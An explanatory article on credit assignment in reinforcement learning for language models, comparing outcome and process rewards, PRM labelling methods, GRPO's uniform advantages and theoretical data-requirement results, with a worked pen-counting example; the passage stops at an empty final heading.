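# Process reward models and implicit process rewards: can token-level credit be obtained from outcome rewards alone?

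## What is the credit assignment problem, and what do outcome and process rewards each tell a model?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule or a second model scores the result with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the reward arrives only after a long run of actions, so it is unclear how much each action contributed to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. It is severe for large language models because they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and in mathematics usually only the final answer is easy to check. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and about 23,000 for the model DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

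A small case is enough to see the difficulty. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and 4 boxes of 10 pens, gives away 35 pens, and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. How many pens does each class get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 5 × 12 = 60.
2. 4 × 10 = 40.
3. 60 + 40 = 100.
4. 100 − 35 = 75.
5. 75 ÷ 5 = 15, so each class gets 15 pens.

The right answer is 13. Steps 1 to 3 are correct, step 4 gets the number of remaining pens wrong (it should be 65), and step 5 divides correctly but uses the wrong number from step 4.

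An outcome reward is one score for the whole response, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. Here it is 0, and it would also be 0 if the model had misread the question in its first line. A process reward is a score for part of a response, such as a step or a token. A person grading this solution step by step might give 1, 1, 1 and then 0, which shows that the error is in the fourth step. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a model or rule that scores whole responses, and a process reward model (PRM) is one that scores their parts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that the difference matters most on hard problems, because most of a model's solutions to them contain an error somewhere and another score of 0 adds little information.

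### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats writing a response as a series of choices, each of which adds one token. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the next token. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy, such as the five lines above. A prefix is the prompt plus everything written up to some point. We can also treat each whole step as one choice, which keeps the example short.

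The value of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the policy continues from there. With rewards of 0 and 1, that is the chance of finishing with the right answer. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Prefix ends after | Human label of the step | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | – | 0.60 | – |
| step 1 | correct | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| step 2 | correct | 0.70 | +0.05 |
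| step 3 | correct | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| step 4 | incorrect | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| step 5 | none (after the first error) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The value after step 4 is not quite zero because the policy sometimes notices a slip and corrects it.

The advantage of a token or step is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. Suppose that after step 3 the policy writes "65" seven times in eight and "75" one time in eight. It succeeds 90% of the time after "65" and 10% of the time after "75". Its average success rate is therefore 0.80, the value in the table. Writing "65" has an advantage of +0.10, and writing "75" has an advantage of −0.70. Since a prefix and a step together determine the next prefix, the advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) writes the advantage of reasoning steps this way.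 The changes in the table add up to −0.60, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.60.

Training does not have access to this table. The plain policy-gradient update, in its simplest form, samples a rollout and moves the model's parameters in the direction

R · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where R is the outcome reward, yₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the prefix before it, and π is the policy. Each term of the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely, and R multiplies all of them. A wrong rollout with R = 0 therefore changes nothing, and a right one makes every one of its tokens more likely, useful or not. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from R to reduce the noise in this estimate. With the starting value of 0.60 as the baseline, the pen solution has a multiplier of −0.60 and a correct solution has +0.40. In practice "advantage" also names this multiplier,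 whether or not it is a good estimate of the true advantage of the token it multiplies.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second network to predict the value at each token. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn token-level values from a reward that usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and gives token t of rollout i the advantage

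Âᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The position t appears on the left of this formula and nowhere on the right. Every token of a rollout receives the same number.

Suppose ten rollouts for the pen problem contain six right answers and four wrong ones. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each token of a right rollout gets about +0.82 and each token of a wrong one about −1.22. In the solution above, the line "5 × 12 = 60" gets −1.22, the same as the mistake, but it gets +0.82 wherever it opens a correct solution. A related method, RLOO, uses the average reward of the other rollouts as the baseline, so every token of the wrong solution would get 0 − 6/9, or about −0.67. Zhang calls this kind of uniform credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories", though there is also an argument that GRPO contains a process reward model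 despite its uniform credit.

Some details of GRPO change the size of the update without identifying which tokens helped to reach the answer. The original objective divides each rollout's sum by its length, so a token in a long response carries less weight than one in a short response. It also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of samples and penalises drift from a reference model, a frozen language model whose probabilities it compares with the policy's. The limit and the penalty vary from token to token, but neither depends on whether a token helped. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of the ten rollouts had been right, its tokens would have received +3.0. If all ten had received the same reward,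 every numerator would have been zero and the rewards would have contributed nothing to the update.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant of GRPO that uses process rewards. A PRM scores each step, the method normalises those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Tokens in different steps can then receive different advantages, but this variant requires a PRM, and training one ordinarily requires step labels.

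### Where step labels come from, and what they cost

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers then discarded about 20% of the data, partly because some annotators agreed poorly with others, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

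Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked on a much larger scale and with harder problems. They collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, a dataset they named PRM800K. Before the main phase, each labeller had to grade 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first bad step in each solution. Human labelling was too expensive to use for comparing labelling schemes, so the team used its largest reward model in place of the labellers. Such labels also describe the solutions of one model and may transfer poorly to the mistakes of another.

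*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with sampling. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a "completer" model continues the solution several times from the end of the step, and a program checks each final answer. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The method needs a known final answer for each problem. With eight continuations per step, it produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to problems from the harder MATH dataset.

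Labelling steps with rollouts takes a lot of computation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 80 extra rollouts per instruction for a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step. In the paper's experiments, collecting data this way took 38.8 times the computation of training an outcome reward model (ORM). The count of 80 covers only one solution per problem, and real datasets contain several. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started with about 500,000 problems, six to eight responses to each and eight continuations per step. If we assume ten steps per response, that comes to between 240 and 320 million continuations. Continuations from late steps are short, so the total computation is smaller than this count suggests, but it is still large.

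*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the amount of sampling with a binary search. The method samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first. A ten-step solution then needs at most four rounds of sampling instead of ten. The search finds the position of the first error, which is also where Lightman and colleagues' labels stop.

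Sampled labels also contain errors. When Wang and colleagues graded 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations agreed with them 86% of the time, and the agreement fell as the number of continuations grew. The pen example shows how that can happen. After the slip in step 4, the policy still succeeds one time in ten, so the chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the slip is labeled a good step is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies the same problem, in which the completer repairs the error and the flawed step gets the credit. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a weak completer fails from a good step. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in these labels mainly to the completer's limitations.

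A third approach, shown in the last column of the table, defines the process reward as the change in value from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues, who call this change "progress", and Yuan and colleagues both use this definition. Subtracting the previous value helps isolate a step's merit, because a raw value also reflects everything before the step. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, ranking by raw value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it starts from a strong prefix, and discards one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a weaker prefix.

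Measuring a change by sampling uses the same continuations as before, but the result is noisier. In the pen example, step 2 raises the value from 0.65 to 0.70. With eight continuations from each prefix, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, more than four times the change. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 175 continuations from each prefix (calculated here from the example's invented values). Eight continuations per prefix are enough to detect a mistake that lowers the value by 0.70, but not the small gains from ordinary good steps. Setlur and colleagues train a model to predict progress from sampled data, so that new solutions need no fresh continuations.

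Step labels have since come from other sources, including a large language model that Zhang and colleagues had judge each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe mixed schemes such as ActPRM, which uses human annotators only where the automatic signals are uncertain. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but its review of earlier work finds that most step labels still come from human annotators or sampled continuations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes obtaining reliable labels without exhaustive annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

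### Two meanings of a good step

These methods measure different things. A human annotator mostly judges whether a step is logically correct. Continuations measure whether the policy is likely to succeed after the step, and a change in value measures whether the step raised that chance. In the pen solution, correctness and likely success agree on the first four steps, but in general a policy can be likely to fail after a correct step or to succeed after an incorrect one.

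Step 5 is valid arithmetic on the number it was given, but it lowers the chance of success from 0.10 to zero because it ends the solution before the policy can correct the earlier error. A step that restates the question is also correct, and often leaves the chance of success unchanged. If the last line had instead read "75 ÷ 5 = 13", it would have been false but would have raised the chance of success from 0.10 to 1. The outcome reward would also have been 1, even though the solution contained two errors.

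Another difference is that a step's value depends on which policy continues the solution, while its correctness does not. After the false line 100 − 35 = 75, a policy that rechecks its work might still succeed nine times in ten, so the error would reduce its chance of success very little. Setlur and colleagues make this point about very capable models, which can succeed from almost any step, so their success rates barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

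Researchers disagree about what a process reward should measure. Zhang and colleagues hold that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model trained on continuation labels is instead a value model, which predicts future success. As evidence, they report that a PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples was better at finding the first error in a solution than one trained on 860,000 continuation-labelled samples, with average ProcessBench scores of 56.5 and 40.1. Setlur and colleagues, replying to the older view that steps should be judged by correctness, argue that process rewards exist to raise the final success rate, and that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer.

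Human labelling instructions have sometimes combined a step's correctness with its progress towards a solution. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or would have to be undone for the solution to succeed. Lightman and colleagues' detailed instructions reserved "positive" for correct steps that made progress and "neutral" for correct steps that did not. Their best-performing method for scoring solutions counted neutral steps as positive, which largely removed the progress requirement.

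Whether outcome rewards alone can provide credit, even in principle, depends on what "credit" means. A step's chance of success is an average of outcome rewards, so sampling enough continuations will measure it to any precision. Logical correctness is not defined in terms of outcome rewards, and no number of continuations would show that "75 ÷ 5 = 13" is false if the only thing checked is the final answer, 13.

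## Does a policy gradient on outcome rewards already give each token the right credit?

If credit means a token's effect on the policy's chance of success, the plain policy-gradient update gives every token the right credit on average, even though it weights all the tokens in a rollout equally. The credit is noisy in any single batch, and the noise grows with response length.

### Why the credit is right on average

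Let gₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes token t more likely. The plain update from one rollout is R · Σₜ gₜ. Let V(sₜ) be the value of the prefix and Q(sₜ, yₜ) its value after the policy adds yₜ. The token's true advantage is A(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ). The proof takes three steps.

1. Hold a prefix and its next token fixed, and average over everything the policy might write afterwards. The direction gₜ stays the same and R averages to Q(sₜ, yₜ), so E[R gₜ] = E[Q(sₜ, yₜ) gₜ].
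2. At any prefix s, the directions average to zero over the policy's possible next tokens, because the probabilities always add up to 1: Σ_y π(y | s) ∇ log π(y | s) = Σ_y ∇π(y | s) = ∇1 = 0. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prefix therefore leaves the average unchanged.
3. V(sₜ) is such a number. Subtracting it at each position and adding up the positions gives

E[R · Σₜ gₜ] = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, yₜ) gₜ].

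The left side needs only outcome rewards, and the right side contains the true advantage of every token. This is a version of the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampled reward as an "unbiased but high-variance" estimate of Q.

A PRM that returned exact advantages would therefore not change the average update. It could only make the update less noisy. A PRM that scored logical correctness would change the average, because it would train the policy towards a different goal.

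Giving every token in a rollout the same score is consistent with the proof, because a token's average credit comes from many rollouts. Across those rollouts, a token that raises the chance of success is followed by a high score more often than an irrelevant token is.

### An example with one decisive token

Suppose a policy starts its response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. It succeeds 80% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. The value of the prompt is 0.6, so A has an advantage of +0.2 and B has an advantage of −0.2. With 0.6 as the baseline, correct rollouts again score +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. The last column of the table gives each rollout's estimate of the gradient for one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A. This estimate is the rollout's score multiplied by 0.5 after A and by −0.5 after B.

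| First token | Answer | Probability | Score | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| A | wrong | 0.10 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| B | right | 0.20 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | wrong | 0.30 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Rollouts that start with A have an average score of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2, and those that start with B have an average score of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.2. These averages equal the true advantages of A and B.

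Individual rollouts are much less reliable. Three in ten push the first token's probabilities the wrong way, either because the policy chose A and failed or because it chose B and succeeded. The gradient estimates average 0.1, the correct value, but their standard deviation is 0.22. If the scores were exact advantages, every rollout would give 0.1.

Suppose that later in the response the policy writes "so" or "thus", each with probability 0.5, and the choice doesn't affect its 60% success rate. Rollouts with "so" have an average score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0. The word therefore gets no credit on average, but it gets +0.4 or −0.6 in each rollout.

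In a small batch those numbers rarely cancel. If six of ten rollouts are right, and five of the ten contain "so" while the other five contain "thus", there is a 52% chance that at least four of the six right answers contain the same word. That word then has an average score of at least +0.2, as much as the decisive token A should get, although in the next batch the other word may score higher.

The argument over uniform credit is therefore about variance and how many rollouts it takes to average out the noise. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPPO* that if only k of a response's T tokens decide the outcome, uniform scores weaken the signal at those tokens by a factor of k/T. The plain update does not do this, because A's score averages 0.2 whether the response has two tokens or two thousand. They are right, however, that the remaining T − k positions add gradient whose expected contribution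 is zero.

### How the noise grows with length

In the example, each choice between "so" and "thus" adds 0.06 to the variance of a one-rollout gradient estimate without changing its mean. If a response contains N such choices, each with its own parameter, the variance from them and the first token is 0.05 + 0.06N. The true gradient for the first token is 0.1. Reducing the total noise to that size requires averaging over about 5 + 6N rollouts, or 605 for 100 irrelevant choices and 6,005 for 1,000 (worked here).

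Real training is less extreme. Tokens share parameters, so rollouts for other prompts also supply signal. Most tokens are also nearly certain, which makes their gₜ very small. For a choice with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the average squared size of gₜ, measured at the model's output scores, is about 1/25 of the value for an even choice. The noise therefore comes mainly from tokens where the policy had plausible alternatives.

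The variance of the sum still grows with length, because directions at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) compares the sum of these directions to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, going from 500 tokens for grade-school problems to 23,000 for AIME problems multiplies the variance by 46 and the standard deviation by about 6.8, if the share of uncertain tokens stays the same.

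Exact advantages would remove most of this growth. As in the pen example, the advantages along a rollout add up to the outcome minus the value of the prompt. Each advantage averages zero given the prefix before it, so the advantages are uncorrelated and their average squares add up to the variance of R, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the example. With uniform scores, the average squared multiplier is 0.24 for every token, while with exact advantages the average squares total 0.24 over the whole response, whatever its length (worked here). This reduction is roughly the most that a perfect token-level method could gain, and any real method gains less because its estimates contain errors.

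*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) splits the variance into two factors, the size of the gradient direction and the variance of the score after subtracting the baseline. Rare tokens increase the first factor most. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the squared size of the gradient direction is nearly 10,000 times as large for the unlikely token as for the likely one, so a single unlikely token in a wrong rollout can dominate an update.

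Li, Xu and colleagues found direct evidence that this noise affects training. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, with ordinary group baselines, runs often improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient surged and performance collapsed. They replaced the group average with a baseline that varies by token and gives more weight to rollouts with larger accumulated gradients. With four rollouts per prompt, this method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. The new baseline does not estimate which tokens helped, so the improvement suggests that reducing noise can help considerably on its own.

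### What breaks the equality in practice

The proof assumes that the current policy generated the rollouts and that the scores are not rescaled in a way that depends on those rollouts. GRPO departs from these assumptions in several ways, some of them harmless. For example, it includes the rollout being scored in the group average, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts (0.9 for ten) without changing its direction. RLOO avoids this by excluding that rollout from its baseline.

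Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected update for one prompt still points along its true gradient, because the mix of right and wrong rollouts in a group only affects how far the update moves along the difference between the average direction of right rollouts and that of wrong ones. The division multiplies the gradient by a factor that approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)) in large groups, where p is the success rate (worked here), so very easy and very hard prompts get extra weight. Relative credit among the tokens of a prompt stays the same, but the sum over prompts no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate.

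Dividing each rollout's sum by its length does more harm, because it changes the credit within a prompt. In the pen problem, the policy has a 10% chance of success after the slip "100 − 35 = 75". If it can then take a short route, for a total of 100 tokens, or a long one, for 200, with a 10% chance either way, neither choice has any advantage. With the baseline of 0.6, the average score from this point is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.5. Divided by length, it becomes −0.005 for the short route and −0.0025 for the long one, so training favours the long route. From a prefix with a 90% chance of success, the sign reverses and training favours the short route (worked here). With this division, the second step of the proof fails because a response's length depends on tokens that come after the prefix.

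Stale rollouts are a third source of bias. Trainers often generate a large batch and then update the policy several times, so later updates use text from an older policy. An exact correction weights each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. That ratio can become very large over a long response. If each of 100 tokens has become 1.1 times as likely, the ratio is about 13,800. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token, which corrects for the choice of that token but not for the prefix before it or the continuation after it, which both still come from the old policy.

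They also clip these ratios, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction set by its score. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. On later updates, clipping affects tokens unevenly. With a limit of 1.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 reaches the limit after rising by 0.002, while one that starts at 0.5 has to rise by 0.1.

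A biased update, which gives tokens the wrong credit on average, isn't necessarily worse than an unbiased one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The paper's best guarantees come from dropping the correction for stale rollouts, and allowing the correction's clipped weights to vary more widely makes the guarantees worse.

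### Does outcome supervision need more data?

The expectation argument leaves open how much data it takes to learn from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) address this question in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. In their setting, each of H steps has its own reward. Process supervision reveals all of these rewards, while outcome supervision reveals only their total, which lies between 0 and 1.

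Their method is simple. It fits a model of the step rewards so that the predicted rewards add up to the observed totals, with the smallest possible squared error. It then uses this model to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the result to any algorithm that expects them. For a policy π, the difference between its expected reward under the fitted model and its true expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

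H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded responses and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often π takes that action in that situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

Under this bound, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as much data for the same accuracy. This increase is substantial, but it is polynomial in the number of steps rather than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that process supervision has no large statistical advantage when coverage is good, and that any performance gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

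The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel. A model might assign too much reward to step 2 and too little to step 5, by the same amount, and still predict every total correctly. The proof rules this out when many different histories lead to the same situation. If the early errors varied between those histories, the later errors could not cancel all of them, and some predicted totals would be wrong.

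Text generated token by token does not have this property, because the situation before each token is the entire prefix, and two different histories never lead to the same prefix. The same paper acknowledges that, for language models at the token level, its coverage measure C essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. This is the ratio from the discussion of stale rollouts. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely, C is about 13,800, and C multiplies the amount of data needed. The conclusion that outcomes suffice is therefore much weaker for language models than for a robot that can reach the same position by many routes.

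The theorem also uses "process reward" to mean only one part of the total reward. When a program checks only the final answer, the natural step rewards are 0 for every token except the last, so revealing them adds no information. Human correctness labels and estimates of a prefix's value are different quantities, and the theorem does not compare training on them with training on outcomes.

Jia and colleagues also prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, while using raw values can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. For text, the advantages along a response add up to its outcome minus a constant, so the response with the highest total is still a right answer. Raw values add up to more when a response spends more steps at promising prefixes, so padding can raise the total reward.

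### When outcomes are much harder to learn from

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) measures more exactly how much data is needed to learn from outcome labels. It considers responses of H steps, each earning a reward of up to 1. A learner that sees only the total reward needs on the order of H⁴/ε² responses to come within ε of the best policy, and no algorithm can do better in general. With step rewards, the known lower bound is H³/ε². The hard case behind the H⁴/ε² result is a fixed chain of steps with two actions at each, so the extra factor of H comes only from compressing H rewards into one number.

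Both results assume that the outcome is a sum, but a mathematical solution is often correct only if every step is. Ren and Xie show that for this kind of outcome, the data requirement can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even when the data contain each correct action about half the time. Almost every response fails at some step, and a label of 0 doesn't show which one. Under their bound, coming within 1/8 of the best policy with 20 steps takes at least 262,144 responses.

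*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds the same divide when it splits each episode into m segments and gives feedback on each. If the feedback is a sum of rewards, using more segments barely speeds up learning. If the feedback is binary, as it is from an answer checker, the bounds contain a factor of exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the episode length and r is the largest reward for a step. With H·r = 20, going from one segment to ten reduces that factor from about 22,000 to 2.7.

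For a learner that collects its own data, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that about C·H³/ε² episodes are enough under suitable assumptions, where C is a related coverage measure. They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more episodes than step feedback as the number of reward parameters grows. The offline method of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it can fail altogether here, because the learner may get stuck where it never sees the data that would correct the model. Their general algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together, but it requires a nested optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. A simpler version works when each action has a fixed result, as in text generation. Language model trainers use neither algorithm, and the bounds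 measure how much data is needed, not computing time.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study policy gradients that start from a pretrained model, which is closer to practice. If that model gives the correct response a reasonable probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly as 1/α. If it does little better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose a response has 30 tokens with two options each, and only one sequence is correct. The expected gradient is still right, but guessing succeeds about once in a billion attempts, and until then every reward is 0 and the plain update does nothing. With a process reward that checked each token as it was written, the policy would find the sequence in about 60 single-token attempts. Their analysis assumes one correct response per prompt, but real problems usually have many, which makes a first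 success far more likely.

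## In what sense is GRPO a process reward model?

GRPO samples several rollouts for each prompt, and two or more of them often begin with the same tokens. Each shared token therefore has several outcomes, so some of the averaging that makes token credit correct happens within a single batch. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO's update is the same as one using a PRM that scores each shared stretch of text with the average outcome of the rollouts that contain it. They argue that separately trained PRMs may therefore bring GRPO little benefit.

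The proof is correct under its assumptions, but it only rearranges the terms of GRPO's existing update, so each token receives the same credit as before. The amount of step-level information in the update depends on how much text the rollouts happen to share.

### Rollouts that share a prefix form a tree

The paper illustrates the idea with six rollouts, using letters for tokens. Rollouts 1 and 2 share an opening, rollouts 3 to 5 all begin with JKL, and rollout 6 shares nothing with the others. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.42 and their sample standard deviation, which divides by five instead of six, is 0.376.

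| Rollout | Opening | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | shared by these two | 0.5 each | +0.221 each |
| 3 | JKL, then M | 1 | +1.550 |
| 4 and 5 | JKL | 0 each | −1.107 each |
| 6 | its own | 0.5 | +0.221 |

The six rollouts form a tree, with the whole group at the root, the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6} branching from it, and single rollouts at the leaves. Sullivan and Koller write λ for a set of rollouts that are identical up to some token. Each set corresponds to a stretch of text that starts where its rollouts diverge from the rest of the larger set above it and ends where they diverge from each other. The score of that stretch is the mean reward of its rollouts.

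The score for JKL is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −0.221. Ordinary GRPO, which never calculates this number, multiplies the gradient of J by +1.550 in rollout 3 and by −1.107 in each of rollouts 4 and 5, for a total of −0.664. Using the tree's advantage multiplies it by −0.221 in each of the three rollouts, which also totals −0.664.

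### The proof and its assumptions

The version of GRPO in the proof adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides by N, the total number of tokens:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ (Pᵢ,ₜ · aᵢ − Dᵢ,ₜ).

Here aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. P is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollouts, and D is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The proof then fixes a position t and a set λ of K rollouts that are identical through token t.

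1. The K rollouts have the same prefix and the same next token, so they have the same P and the same D. Their terms in GRPO add up to P · Σ aᵢ − K · D.
2. The sum of their advantages is (Σ rᵢ − K · r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the group mean and σ the standard deviation. This equals K · (r̄_λ − r̄)/σ, where r̄_λ is the mean reward within the set.
3. The quantity (r̄_λ − r̄)/σ is the advantage that the tree gives to the shared token. Writing it as A_λ, the K terms add up to K · (P · A_λ − D), which is what a PRM-based objective would contain.
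4. At every position, each rollout that is still running belongs to exactly one such set. Adding up the sets and positions gives the same total for both objectives.

The gradients are equal too, because the advantages are fixed numbers and P and D are the same functions of the policy's parameters in both cases. The argument works whenever each rollout has one multiplier and all tokens have equal weight, so it also applies to RLOO and the plain policy gradient with a baseline (worked here).

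The equal weighting is one of the paper's two assumptions. The original GRPO objective instead divides each rollout's sum by its own length. Suppose half the rollouts in a group are correct, so correct rollouts have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. A correct 200-token rollout and an incorrect 100-token rollout start with the same token. The tree gives that token a score of zero, but the length-normalised update gives it 1/200 − 1/100 = −0.005.

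The equality holds again if the tree uses a mean that weights each rollout in inverse proportion to its length (worked out here). That mean no longer estimates the chance of success after the prefix, because shorter responses count more. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of problem across GRPO-style methods in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, where unequal weights within a group systematically bias the gradient on shared prefix tokens. Sullivan and Koller's choice of the equally weighted objective is reasonable, since it is standard in common training software.

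The other assumption is that the trainer updates the policy once per batch, so P equals 1 and clipping has no effect. With more updates, the algebra above still works for any value of P, but clipping breaks the equivalence because its effect depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose the shared word's ratio in the same two rollouts rises to 1.3, with a limit of 1.2. Clipping removes the word's gradient in the right rollout, where the advantage is positive, but leaves the full downward gradient in the wrong rollout, where the advantage is negative. GRPO therefore lowers the word's probability, while an objective that used the tree's score of zero would not change it (worked here).

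Trainers reuse batches in practice. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh et al., 2026) compared GRPO trained on fresh rollouts with GRPO trained on rollouts from an older policy, and found that training on the older policy's rollouts did as well or significantly better. When a batch is reused, the theorem is exact only for the first update on that batch.

### What the hidden scores measure

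Sullivan and Koller define a PRM broadly, as any function that divides a response into segments and assigns each a reward. An ORM is the trivial case with one segment. By that definition the tree is a PRM, but it differs from a trained PRM in several ways that affect credit assignment.

A trained PRM can score a new response. The tree's scores exist only within one group, after a checker has graded every rollout. A response sampled alone has no other rollout to share a prefix with, so its only score is its outcome. The same prefix can score well in one group and badly in the next. Such scores cannot guide a search or rank candidate answers when the right answer is unknown.

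Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its set has one member and its score is just the outcome reward. If the pen solution from the first section diverged after its first line, every later line would get the same score, whether it was the slip "100 − 35 = 75" or one of the correct lines around it.

Even where many rollouts share a step, the score compares the mean outcome of the prefix ending in that step with the mean of the whole group, which estimates the value of the prompt. The step's advantage instead compares the prefix's value with that of the preceding prefix, so the score does not estimate it. The table below uses the invented values from the pen example, assumes enough rollouts to measure each one exactly, and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

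| Step | Value after it | Tree score | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2. 4 × 10 = 40 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 3. 60 + 40 = 100 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4. 100 − 35 = 75 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| 5. 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

Step 5 gets the worst tree score, although step 4 caused nearly all the harm. The average update is still correct, because the two columns differ only by a number that depends on the prefix before the step. But anyone who used the tree scores to judge individual steps would mistake step 5 for the main error.

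The tree contains the data for a better comparison. If some rollouts continue a shared prefix with "65" and others with "75", the difference between their average outcomes isolates the effect of that choice. Zhang proves more generally that restoring the state before an action and comparing two alternatives gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. GRPO does not make this comparison at each fork, but methods that deliberately create shared prefixes can.

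### How much do rollouts overlap?

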